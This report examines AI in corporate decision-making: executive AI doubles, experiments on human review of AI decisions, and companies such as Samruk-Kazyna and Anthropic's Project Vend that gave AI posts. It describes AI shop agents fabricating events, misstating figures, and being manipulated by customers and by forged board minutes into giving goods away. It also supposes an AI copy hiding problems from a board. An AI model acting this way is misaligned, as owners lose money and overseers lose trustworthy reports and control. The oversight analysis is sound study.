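Whether an AI copy would reproduce an executive's self-interest is harder to predict. In Ferreira and Li's model, a chief executive hides hard problems from the board because she fears dismissal. Her copy would have no job or bonus to lose, but if it learned from her record, it might hide the problems anyway. A copy that always favoured what she favours would serve the owners' interests no better than she does.

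The owners might even be worse off with the copy than with the original manager, because they can influence her through pay and the threat of dismissal. One of Hanson's emulated managers would presumably still care about these, but a language model trained on her emails might not. The owners could edit the copy, for example by instructing it to report every problem to the board, but it would then serve them better because it behaved differently from her.

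### Speaking for an executive and deciding for one

Executives have begun to use AI copies of themselves to speak for them. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the financial technology company Circle, trained an AI agent on his interviews, writing and internal communications. More than 1,000 employees can consult it before going to him, as Sarah Kessler describes in The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). The chief marketing officer of the cloud storage company Wasabi missed a board meeting and presented through a video of his AI avatar.

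A copy that only speaks for an executive leaves that executive in charge, provided they can correct what it says. The Wasabi avatar, for example, resembles a recorded speech. A copy makes decisions if its answers take effect without the executive's involvement, as they would if Allaire's agent could approve a budget. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) discusses "manager clone agents" that would take on routine managerial work and are meant to reproduce a manager's decision logic as well as their voice and style. The Wade test suggests that AI could already write convincingly as a particular chief executive in 2024, but the digital-twin studies give little reason to trust a copy to make new decisions on that person's behalf.

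An AI copy that is only meant to speak for someone can end up deciding for them, without anyone giving it more power. Suppose an employee asks the chief executive's bot whether he would support a new product. The bot says he probably wouldn't, so she drops the idea, and he never hears of it. The bot only made a prediction, but it had the same effect as a rejection. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) gives the example of Maya, a design team lead whose colleagues begin to treat her AI twin as Maya for routine purposes. At Zapier, Foster was considering letting staff ask the Wade Bot for advice, but said it would need disclaimers so that they didn't treat its answers as his directives.

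Some people resist talking to an AI copy of a person. Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer at Harvard Business School, offered students meetings with his AI double and told Kessler, "They actually want to meet me." Employees may feel the same about a chief executive, but a bot has the advantage of answering at once when the executive has no free time for three weeks.

Colleagues may also trust a copy too much because they know the original. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the average results of five experiments for people and for their digital twins. The experts' predictions were less accurate for the twins. A board that had worked with a chief executive for ten years might likewise predict her decisions more accurately than her copy's.

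A firm could measure how far the copy's answers differ from the chief executive's by sending her some of the employees' questions too, without showing her the copy's answers. The useful measure would be how often her answer would have led the employee to act differently. The firm would need to keep checking, because she may change her mind while the copy goes on giving her old answers. The start-up Sensay plans to make copies of departing employees that their employers can keep consulting. If a firm did this with a chief executive, managers could still be asking her copy what to do after the board had dismissed her.

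## Experiments on human oversight of AI decisions

A firm that doubts its AI's judgement can have a person check each decision and veto the bad ones. This helps only if the person stops more mistakes than they add. Hundreds of experiments show how well people do this kind of task, although very few involve executives.

### How people and AI do together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the set-ups, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as an executive does with an AI adviser.

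People did considerably better with AI than without it. But on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). If the better one averaged 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the two together would average about 68.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone, barely better than guessing, and 69% with the AI. At identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro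 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The better of the human and the AI working alone is a demanding standard for the combination, because a firm may find out which is better only afterward. A firm that must by law keep a human in the post might reasonably compare the combination with the human alone, and by that standard the AI helps.

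These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. AI agents find and read the studies, and update the results as new studies appear. By October 2026 they had covered 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35.

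That second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers had also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The agents may also have misread some papers. But almost none of these studies were in the earlier set, so the shortfall doesn't seem limited to older AI. The newer studies give less support to the idea that the combination outperforms both the human and the AI when the human is the stronger of the two. People gained much less from generative AI when they were better than it at the task.

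### When a veto pays

As an AI becomes more accurate, a human reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of an AI's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers. If the AI is right 70% of the time, it makes 30 errors in every 100 decisions. The reviewer corrects 12 of them and spoils 3.5 of the 70 right answers, so review raises accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 2 of its 5 errors and spoils 4.75 of its 95 right answers, so review lowers accuracy by 2.75 points. At these rates, review stops improving accuracy once the AI is right about 89% of the time.

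If each error she corrects would have harmed the firm ten times as much as a right answer she spoils, then with the better AI she prevents 20 units of harm and causes 4.75, so the veto is a net benefit again.

| Per 100 decisions | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 12 | 2 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| Change in right answers | +8.5 | −2.75 |
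| Net benefit if a corrected error counts ten times as much | +116.5 | +15.25 |

A ten-to-one ratio is plausible for acquisitions, where a wrong veto usually means only missing a decent deal. It is less plausible when doing nothing is also dangerous. A director who wrongly vetoes an emergency loan could bankrupt the company.

Vaccaro and colleagues similarly note that rare errors in medicine and bail decisions can be very harmful. But many of the experiments they pooled measured only overall accuracy, so those experiments can't show how often people prevent such errors.

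The calculation also assumes that the reviewer keeps catching 40% of the errors as the AI improves. She might not, because a better AI makes subtler mistakes and gives her less reason to stay alert. If she caught fewer than about one in ten of the better AI's errors, the veto would do more harm than good, even with the ten-to-one weighting.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Linda Skitka and colleagues found both in a simulated flight task in 1999. People with a reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. They missed events the computer hadn't flagged and followed its advice when it contradicted instruments that were always right.

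An executive makes an omission error if she never asks about a debt that the AI left out of its report. She makes a commission error if she sees the debt in the accounts but still approves the purchase because the AI recommended it.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that experts are also prone to automation bias, which persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. This is a problem for rules that rely on making overseers aware of the bias, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

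### Recruiters with good and bad AI

One of the most informative experiments, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, varied how good the AI was. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview. He told them to consider only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which decisions were right. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

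Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was about 85% accurate, one that was about 75% accurate, or no AI, and told them how accurate their AI was. They judged the first four applications without AI and the next eight with it, learning after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the last 32 applications, which they judged without feedback.

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
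|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 19 |
| 100% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those whose AI was 85% accurate, a difference very unlikely to be chance. They also followed its recommendations less often, 53% of the time compared with 74%. The 53% figure may be unreliable, because recruiters who followed the AI that rarely would have had to catch about 95% of its errors to be right 75% of the time themselves.

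Dell'Acqua concluded that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop making an effort. There is good evidence that people made less effort, but only weak evidence that their decisions were worse. The one-point difference in accuracy between recruiters with the better AI and those with the worse AI could easily be chance. The group with the worse AI came out ahead only when Dell'Acqua also took into account how confident recruiters were, and even then only marginally.

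Popular accounts have gone further. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with none. In Dell'Acqua's results, the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better, though this too could be chance.

Recruiters with the 85% AI would have scored about ten points higher if they had always followed it. Dell'Acqua told those with the perfect AI that it was right in more than 99% of cases, yet they overruled it about 15% of the time, always wrongly. So the recruiters put in too little effort to improve on a good AI, but still overruled it often enough to make the results worse.

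More experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI, which raised their accuracy by about 11 points, compared with 17 points for recruiters with less experience in the field. They gained more from the AI that was 75% accurate. These groups were small, but the pattern is a warning for boards. Board members usually have decades of experience, so they might improve the decisions of a mediocre AI but interfere with those of an excellent one.

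Dell'Acqua also built a model in which reducing effort is a reasonable choice. Suppose a recruiter can always learn the truth about a candidate by checking, but checking is worth her effort only if the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If the AI is 80% sure of its recommendation, she checks and gets the decision right. If a better AI is 92% sure, she doesn't check, and she is wrong 8% of the time. She spends her time better, but the firm makes more mistakes. The same is true of Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss, who also learns less for herself as her adviser improves. Consistent with this model, a survey of knowledge workers cited by Ru found that people who were more confident in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking.

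### Executives who asked ChatGPT

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip-maker Nvidia. Çelebi (2025) explains in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that the participants first looked at a chart of recent prices and privately predicted the price a month later. Half then questioned ChatGPT while the other half talked to one another. Everyone then made a second forecast.

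The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts got worse, whereas those who talked to their peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. Parra-Moyano and his co-authors (2025) suggest that ChatGPT's detailed answers and authoritative tone reassured the executives who used it, while sceptical colleagues restrained the others.

The advice itself may also have been poor. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models overestimate how much recent trends in share prices will continue, and that their forecasts are too optimistic and too certain. Nvidia's share price had risen steeply, so an AI with this fault would have encouraged executives to expect it to keep rising.

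A large weakness of the experiment is that everyone forecast the same company's shares, so the optimists would have looked wise if Nvidia had soared. The change in confidence is more informative because it doesn't depend on what the share price did next. The AI also influenced these executives even though they had committed to a view of their own before consulting it, which is a common recommendation for keeping people independent.

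*AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making* describes another recent experiment, in which researchers deliberately made some of the AI's answers wrong. Participants accepted 73% of the wrong answers without scrutiny and properly overrode only 20%, half the rate of the reviewer in the example above. Right answers raised their accuracy by 25 points, and wrong ones lowered it by 15. On those figures, an AI that was right more than about 38% of the time would improve their results on average. People can therefore benefit from AI overall while being very poor at catching its errors, which a veto depends on them to do.

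The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* describes researchers who brought AI into executive meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian company, and found that it encouraged the executives to consider alternatives. But this was a single company, and considering alternatives doesn't always lead to a better decision.

### Oversight as an excuse

If people are poor at catching an AI's errors, a rule that they must review its decisions could do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green made this argument about governments after examining 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of algorithms. Some of these documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others require a person to have discretion over the result, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

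Green found that people generally fail to oversee algorithms in the way that policies require. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system accepted about three times as many as were correct. American judges often overrule algorithms that assess defendants' risk, mostly to detain people the algorithm would release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

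The promise of oversight can also win approval for a system that people would otherwise reject. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the software, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. Green argued that if the court wouldn't allow COMPAS without human oversight, there was little evidence that adding oversight justified allowing it. He thinks that if an algorithm is so unreliable that people must often overrule it, its owner should improve it or stop using it.

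Organisations can take credit for an algorithm and cite human oversight to avoid blame for it. Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise. When critics objected, the service described it as merely a second opinion that a person would review.

A company board with doubts about letting an AI approve large loans might mistakenly agree once it hears that a manager will review each one, without asking whether the manager can tell a good loan from a bad one. Green wants public agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before they adopt it. A firm has no public to ask, but its board could insist on testing managers with past loans whose outcomes the board already knows.

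Green's evidence comes mostly from error-prone tools of the 2010s and from officials with little time for each case. He also mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who used a child-welfare algorithm overrode many of its errors. Together with the bird-identification result, this suggests that human review sometimes works, which makes it more worthwhile to test each arrangement before relying on it.

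### The moral crumple zone

A human reviewer may also take the blame for decisions they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A maintenance problem cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Part of the core melted.

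The operators made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a filter. Early headlines still blamed human error. Twenty years later, a journalist in a documentary did too, saying the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone.

In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that her phone had distracted her, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one.

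Chief executives usually have more control than plant operators. They choose which AI to buy, how many people will check it and how much time those people get, so it is often fair to blame them when oversight fails. A middle manager who has to approve three hundred AI decisions a day is more likely to be blamed for failures they had little control over.

This changes if the firm hires the executive mainly to sign what its AI decides. That person would be a moral crumple zone by design. Shareholders and courts could punish the executive, but that would do little to improve the next decision.

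Elish's other main case, the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, shows how a human can be nominally in control but unprepared to take over. When ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They lost control, and all 228 people on board died. An executive who had approved an AI's decisions for five years could be similarly unprepared if the AI failed.

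### Making review more useful

The research most supports reviewing fewer decisions and choosing them carefully. Review helps when the reviewer has better judgment than the AI, or when an error would do far more harm than a wrong veto. Someone with forty hours a week can spend six minutes on each of 400 decisions or two hours on each of 20. A firm could let its AI set prices without review and use the reviewer's time for acquisitions, large debts and plant closures.

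AI could help choose which decisions to review. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish "attention signals", which mark a decision as critical, from "action signals", which recommend what to do. A director who gets only attention signals knows which decisions to examine but isn't given an answer to accept. But the AI can flag only the risks it recognises, so the firm should also review some decisions at random.

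Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the AI. The operators at Three Mile Island trusted a misleading gauge because they had no better one, and a director who reads only the AI's summary has the same problem. She could talk to customers or have an analyst work from the original data. The executives in the Nvidia experiment did better with sceptical colleagues than with ChatGPT, which is some evidence for discussing a proposal with people before approving it.

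Splitting the work between a person and an AI may be better than having the person recheck all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that human-AI combinations did better when each handled different parts of a task. For example, the AI might forecast a factory's costs while an executive finds out whether its best engineers would stay. The finding is only a correlation and may reflect other features of those experiments. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance, too few to settle the question.

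Explanations from the AI are a poor substitute for independent information. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but that could be only because explanations persuade people to follow an AI that performs better than they do. Green cites studies in which explanations also increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

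Giving people enough time to review AI decisions is a harder problem. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application without AI and barely less with the good AI, which left little time to find its mistakes. Bosch and colleagues note a similar problem in software, where AI produces work faster than people can review it. A firm that wants proper review may therefore have to slow its AI down, which costs money if rivals don't do the same.

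The reviewer also needs real power to refuse. A manager whose bonus depends on how quickly decisions go through loses money by vetoing them, and will probably do so rarely. The evidence for this comes mainly from accidents and case studies rather than experiments. Power alone is not enough, since American judges have full authority to overrule an algorithm and often use it badly. A firm can log vetoes to see how often its reviewers refuse, but it also needs to find out whether the reviewers were right.

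### From short tasks to strategy

Nearly all this evidence comes from short, repeated tasks with known answers. In about 85% of the comparisons in the 2024 analysis, people chose from a fixed list of options. Executives setting strategy seldom have such a list, and they may wait years for results. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning, skills or an organisation's performance over time.

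Human review looks more promising for strategy. A board can spend weeks on an acquisition, and a bad one may be expensive enough that preventing it justifies mistakenly vetoing many good ones. People may also still be better than AI at strategy, since METR found that AI does worse on tasks with no checkable answer.

Slow feedback makes it harder for people to learn when to trust their own judgment. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable only in fields with stable patterns and good opportunities to learn them. Someone who identifies birds soon finds out about a mistake, but a chief executive may make only three large acquisitions in her career, and the economy, her rivals and luck will all affect how they turn out.

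For the same reason, a firm could hardly measure whether its own veto works. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 78.5%, as in the example, it would have to compare about 400 reviewed decisions with 400 unreviewed ones. At ten major decisions a year, that would take about 80 years.

The firm could get an earlier answer by breaking each decision into predictions it can check sooner. Before buying a rival, the AI and the directors could separately write down how many of the rival's customers will leave within six months, how many engineers will resign, and what merging the computer systems will cost. After a few deals, the board would have dozens of results to compare. These would show whose predictions were more accurate and whether the directors tended to disagree with the AI when it was wrong, but not who was right about the strategy.

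## Companies that have given AI a post

A few companies have gone beyond testing and given AI a board seat or the title of chief executive. To judge how much authority each AI received, an outsider needs to know its title, what it could decide, who could overrule it, and what happened. Companies tend to publicise the title and disclose much less about the rest.

### An AI director in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, owns many of the country's largest companies in oil and gas, mining, transport and energy. On 2 October 2025 it presented a new director, SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) calls SKAI a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights. The fund built it on a Kazakh language model and gave it a record of the board's decisions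 since 2008. The human directors are all men, and Dominican Republic Post's *Inside Kazakhstan’s push to become a regional AI centre* (2026) reports that SKAI appears on a screen at meetings as a smiling young woman in a jacket with Kazakh patterns.

Marabai (2025) reports in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI can vote on strategic and financial matters. The board sets the price of new shares, approves major borrowing, and decides whether to buy or sell stakes of 10% or more in other companies.

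SKAI has only one vote on Samruk-Kazyna's board, which decides by simple majority, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report. Until 20 December 2025 the board had six human members. If they all voted, SKAI could change the result only when they split three to three. The government, as the fund's only shareholder, appoints and dismisses the directors, so it could also remove SKAI at any time. The prime minister chairs the board.

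SKAI first took part on 17 October 2025, when the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% from a year earlier, to 721 billion tenge, and estimated that the full-year total would be well above plan, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). A finance department could have calculated the 75% increase without AI.

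The fund didn't mention any votes in its account of that meeting, although its chief executive told Birchall that SKAI "voted on all the items". SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings between its election on 26 September and the end of the year. The fund publishes attendance but not how each director voted, so outsiders can't tell whether SKAI has ever disagreed with the other directors or whether its vote has ever changed an outcome.

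### SKAI's legal status

Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers SKAI's appointment illegal, probably because the country's law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person to be a director. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025), an article by a lawyer at the Central Asian firm Unicase, quotes this rule.

When an association of minority shareholders questioned the appointment, the fund cited a separate law about itself, under which its board consists of a chair and members "elected by the Fund's sole shareholder". Ospanov replies that this rule determines who chooses the directors, not who is eligible. If it overrode Kazakhstan's ordinary company law, the government could presumably also appoint another company to the board, which that law doesn't allow.

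The legal objection may have little practical effect. Under the company law, the people who can challenge a board decision in court are shareholders and any director who missed the meeting or voted against it. The government is the fund's only shareholder, and it appointed SKAI and all the other directors. Investors would still face some risk if a court did cancel a decision, so Ospanov advises those who do business with the fund to consider asking for a written promise of compensation.

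SKAI's title has also become more modest. The fund first told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) that SKAI was an independent director. A later report, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, lists four independent directors, all human, and lists SKAI simply as a member. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a section of a draft Hong Kong stock market listing document from the fund's railway company, states that the government appointed SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis" to improve transparency and the quality of decisions. SKAI still seems to count as a full member for some purposes. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) gave the size of the board as eight in May 2026, and the fund's own list reaches eight only if it includes SKAI.

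### The people behind SKAI's vote

Ospanov points out that SKAI needs people to upload its papers, set up its participation in meetings and sign its absentee ballots. In 2025, 16 of the board's 21 meetings were absentee meetings, in which directors vote without gathering. The law forbids directors to delegate their work, so Ospanov thinks a court might object to someone else signing for SKAI.

These helpers could also affect how SKAI votes. If an employee left a critical report out of the upload, SKAI might support a project it would otherwise have opposed. Human directors also depend on the papers managers give them, but they can phone an old colleague or visit a building site. SKAI works in what the fund calls a "closed loop" on a domestic supercomputer, which protects the fund's secrets but may make SKAI more dependent on the people who supply its information.

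SKAI may have more influence through its advice than through its vote. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes SKAI as a platform the board uses to analyse past decisions and the fund's investments. If all seven human directors use its analysis to prepare for a meeting, it could influence their seven votes as well as casting its own. Removing SKAI's formal vote would satisfy the regulator but would leave this influence in place.

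The fund is also extending its use of AI well beyond the board. It has combined more than 35 AI agents, for work such as procurement, finance and legal support, into a product called SKAI Assistant, and it wants up to 70% of decisions to have AI support within two years. That support might range from checking a sum to choosing the supplier. Still, the plan could change who in practice makes decisions at the fund's companies much more than one vote on the parent's board does.

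On 1 December 2026 the government replaced the fund's human chief executive. Kemelova (2026) reports in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* that President Tokayev also criticised ineffective boards, bureaucracy and corruption at the $96 billion fund, and ordered reforms within a month. He complained that the fund writes its own procurement rules, does the buying and checks its own compliance.

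SKAI was meant to make the fund more transparent, but fourteen months later the fund's owner still found transparency lacking. This doesn't show that SKAI failed, since the problems are older than SKAI and one vote could hardly have fixed them. SKAI's report at its first meeting also concerned procurement, but it covered how much the fund had bought from domestic producers, not whether the fund had chosen them fairly.

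### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic has disclosed much more about an AI that ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the firm that created Vending-Bench, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of the shop and named the AI Claudius.

Claudius had no executive title but made most of the decisions an owner would make. It chose what to stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers, who were nearly all Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler. The two companies could step in at any time.

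The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. After one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others asked for cubes too. Claudius bought a large batch and sold them below cost. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free.

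Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that discounts would end, but within days it was offering them again. Any customer who argued for long enough could set the prices that Claudius was supposed to set. Some of the real authority over the shop therefore belonged to people who had no position in it and whose interests were opposed to the shop's.

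Claudius behaved most strangely at the end of March 2025. It invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and told customers it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver their orders. It returned to normal the next day. Anthropic couldn't fully explain why this had started or stopped, which would worry any board deciding whether to keep such a manager.

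### Seymour Cash, chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the shop did much better and weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Claudius also got a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Seymour set sales targets, received reports from Claudius, and told it that all financial decisions needed Seymour's approval and that no product could have a margin below 50%. In one message Seymour praised Claudius for earning $408.75 and urged it to "build the empire". The same message gave the amount still needed to reach the quarter's $15,000 target as $12,287.25, about $64 too low.

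Anthropic had hoped that a chief executive, Seymour, would stop Claudius giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. However, Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused, and it refused more than a hundred. Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled. Each of these cost the shop the full price of an item, whereas a discount would have cost only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

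Anthropic gives more credit to procedures. Claudius now had to research prices and delivery dates before quoting them, which made prices higher and waiting times longer but more realistic. It could also see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. A second AI worker, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts and other merchandise, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Anthropic also rewrote the instructions, and its employees grew tired of haggling.

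Because Anthropic changed so many things in the same period, the figures can't show how much each change helped. Anthropic had no comparison shop with the new tools but without a chief executive. Even the fall in discounts may be partly due to the new models and the weary customers.

Anthropic plausibly attributes how little Seymour helped to the fact that it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, the AI it managed, and so had the same weaknesses. The two sometimes chatted all night, and their business messages drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". Other companies that put one AI in charge of another could have the same problem in a less obvious form, since a mistake that got past the first level of review would probably get past the second.

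Humans remained the more useful check. Claudius could not make payments, so it had to go through a person to buy anything. Both AIs were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January delivery until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Another employee stopped Claudius from hiring a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. No procedure required anyone to review these deals. The employees happened to be reading the messages, and a business with thousands of deals a day could not count on that.

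### A muddled election and a forged board decision

Seymour nearly lost the post of chief executive while Anthropic's staff were still voting on its name. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for this name, and Claudius believed it. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused choosing a name with choosing a chief executive, and announced that Mihir himself had won the job. The people running the experiment had to step in and give the post back to Seymour.

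Anthropic later let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test both versions of the system in their newsroom. The reporters persuaded Claudius, working without a chief executive, to give away nearly everything it had, including a PlayStation 5. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

They then tried the version with Seymour. One reporter produced an official-looking document saying the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose purposes included fun for the newspaper's staff. She added forged minutes of a board meeting in which the directors suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. The two AIs accepted the documents, and everything in the shop became free again.

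Several arguments for human predominance rely on the board's power to overrule or dismiss an AI executive. That power is of little use if anyone who can imitate the board can exercise it. Seymour obeyed a forged board decision suspending its powers, as a loyal chief executive should have done had the decision been real. Making it more obedient wouldn't have helped, because the forger exploited its obedience.

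People fall for similar tricks. The FBI records losses of more than $2 billion a year in the United States from email fraud, in which criminals often pose as a boss or a supplier. Companies protect themselves by requiring a phone call to a known number or a second signature before large payments. An AI executive could have the same protection if it accepted orders from the board only through a secure channel. Project Vend tested older models with no special defences against manipulation, so newer ones with better safeguards might succeed where Seymour failed.

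### Tang Yu and Mika

Two earlier appointments drew worldwide attention, but there was little evidence of what the AI did in either post. In August 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese online games company, named an AI called Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. The company said Tang Yu would speed up work, improve its quality and provide data for everyday decisions. That description sounds more like software for managing approvals and reports than a chief executive who chooses a strategy. The appointment came three months before the release of ChatGPT, when language models were much weaker. The parent company kept its human chairman and board, who could overrule or remove Tang Yu.

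News reports later noted that NetDragon's shares had outperformed the Hong Kong market in the months after the appointment. Investors may have liked the publicity, the company's other plans or its games. To credit Tang Yu with the result, NetDragon would have to identify decisions it made and show that a human would have made worse ones.

Dictador, a maker of Colombian rum, also announced an AI chief executive in 2022. Mika is a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics, which also built the better-known Sophia. Dictador said that Mika would help find potential clients and select artists to design its bottles, while human executives would still make major decisions such as dismissing staff. By Dictador's own account, then, Mika was subordinate to the human executives. A robot that gives interviews brings a luxury drinks brand publicity even if it makes no decisions.

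### Buying a company for an AI to run

In 2026 the start-up Skyfall AI set out a plan to buy a small company and let AI run it. This could be a much better test of AI management than a newly opened shop. An established company has accounts from before the purchase, regular customers who aren't trying to trick the manager, and staff who can complain or resign. If its profits fell after AI took over, the owner could compare them with earlier years and with similar companies nearby.

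Humans would keep some duties in any such arrangement. Skyfall, as the owner, could replace the AI or sell the company, and in many places the law would require human directors. Someone would also have to do physical work, and banks, landlords and tax authorities would probably want a person to sign documents and answer questions. It matters more whether the AI could dismiss a long-serving employee or take out a loan without asking a human. One company's results would be weak evidence, since small firms often do well or badly by luck, and a start-up that sells AI has an interest in reporting success. If Skyfall completes a purchase, a record of every time a human stepped in would be more informative than the profits.

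### AI advisers without a title

Most companies that use AI in the boardroom don't give it a title. Birchall reports that in April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Executives and directors reportedly use it to plan agendas, analyse issues before important meetings, and reduce human bias. The agent has no vote, and the directors can ignore anything it produces.

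Planning an agenda can still be a powerful job. Suppose a bank's directors have three hours, and their AI suggests spending two of them on a new app and ten minutes on loans to property developers. They can reject the suggestion, but only if they already suspect the loans deserve more time. In Ru's terms, an AI that chooses which questions people consider is doing some of the steering, even if people make all the decisions.

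Other boards have tried a position between adviser and director. Ospanov describes how International Holding Company, a large investment company in Abu Dhabi, created the post of AI observer for a system called Aiden Insight. Aiden follows board discussions, identifies the main themes, and offers analysis and proposals as directors talk. It can't vote, so it doesn't raise the legal problems that SKAI does. But by contributing to every discussion, it could easily affect decisions more than a member that only votes at the end.

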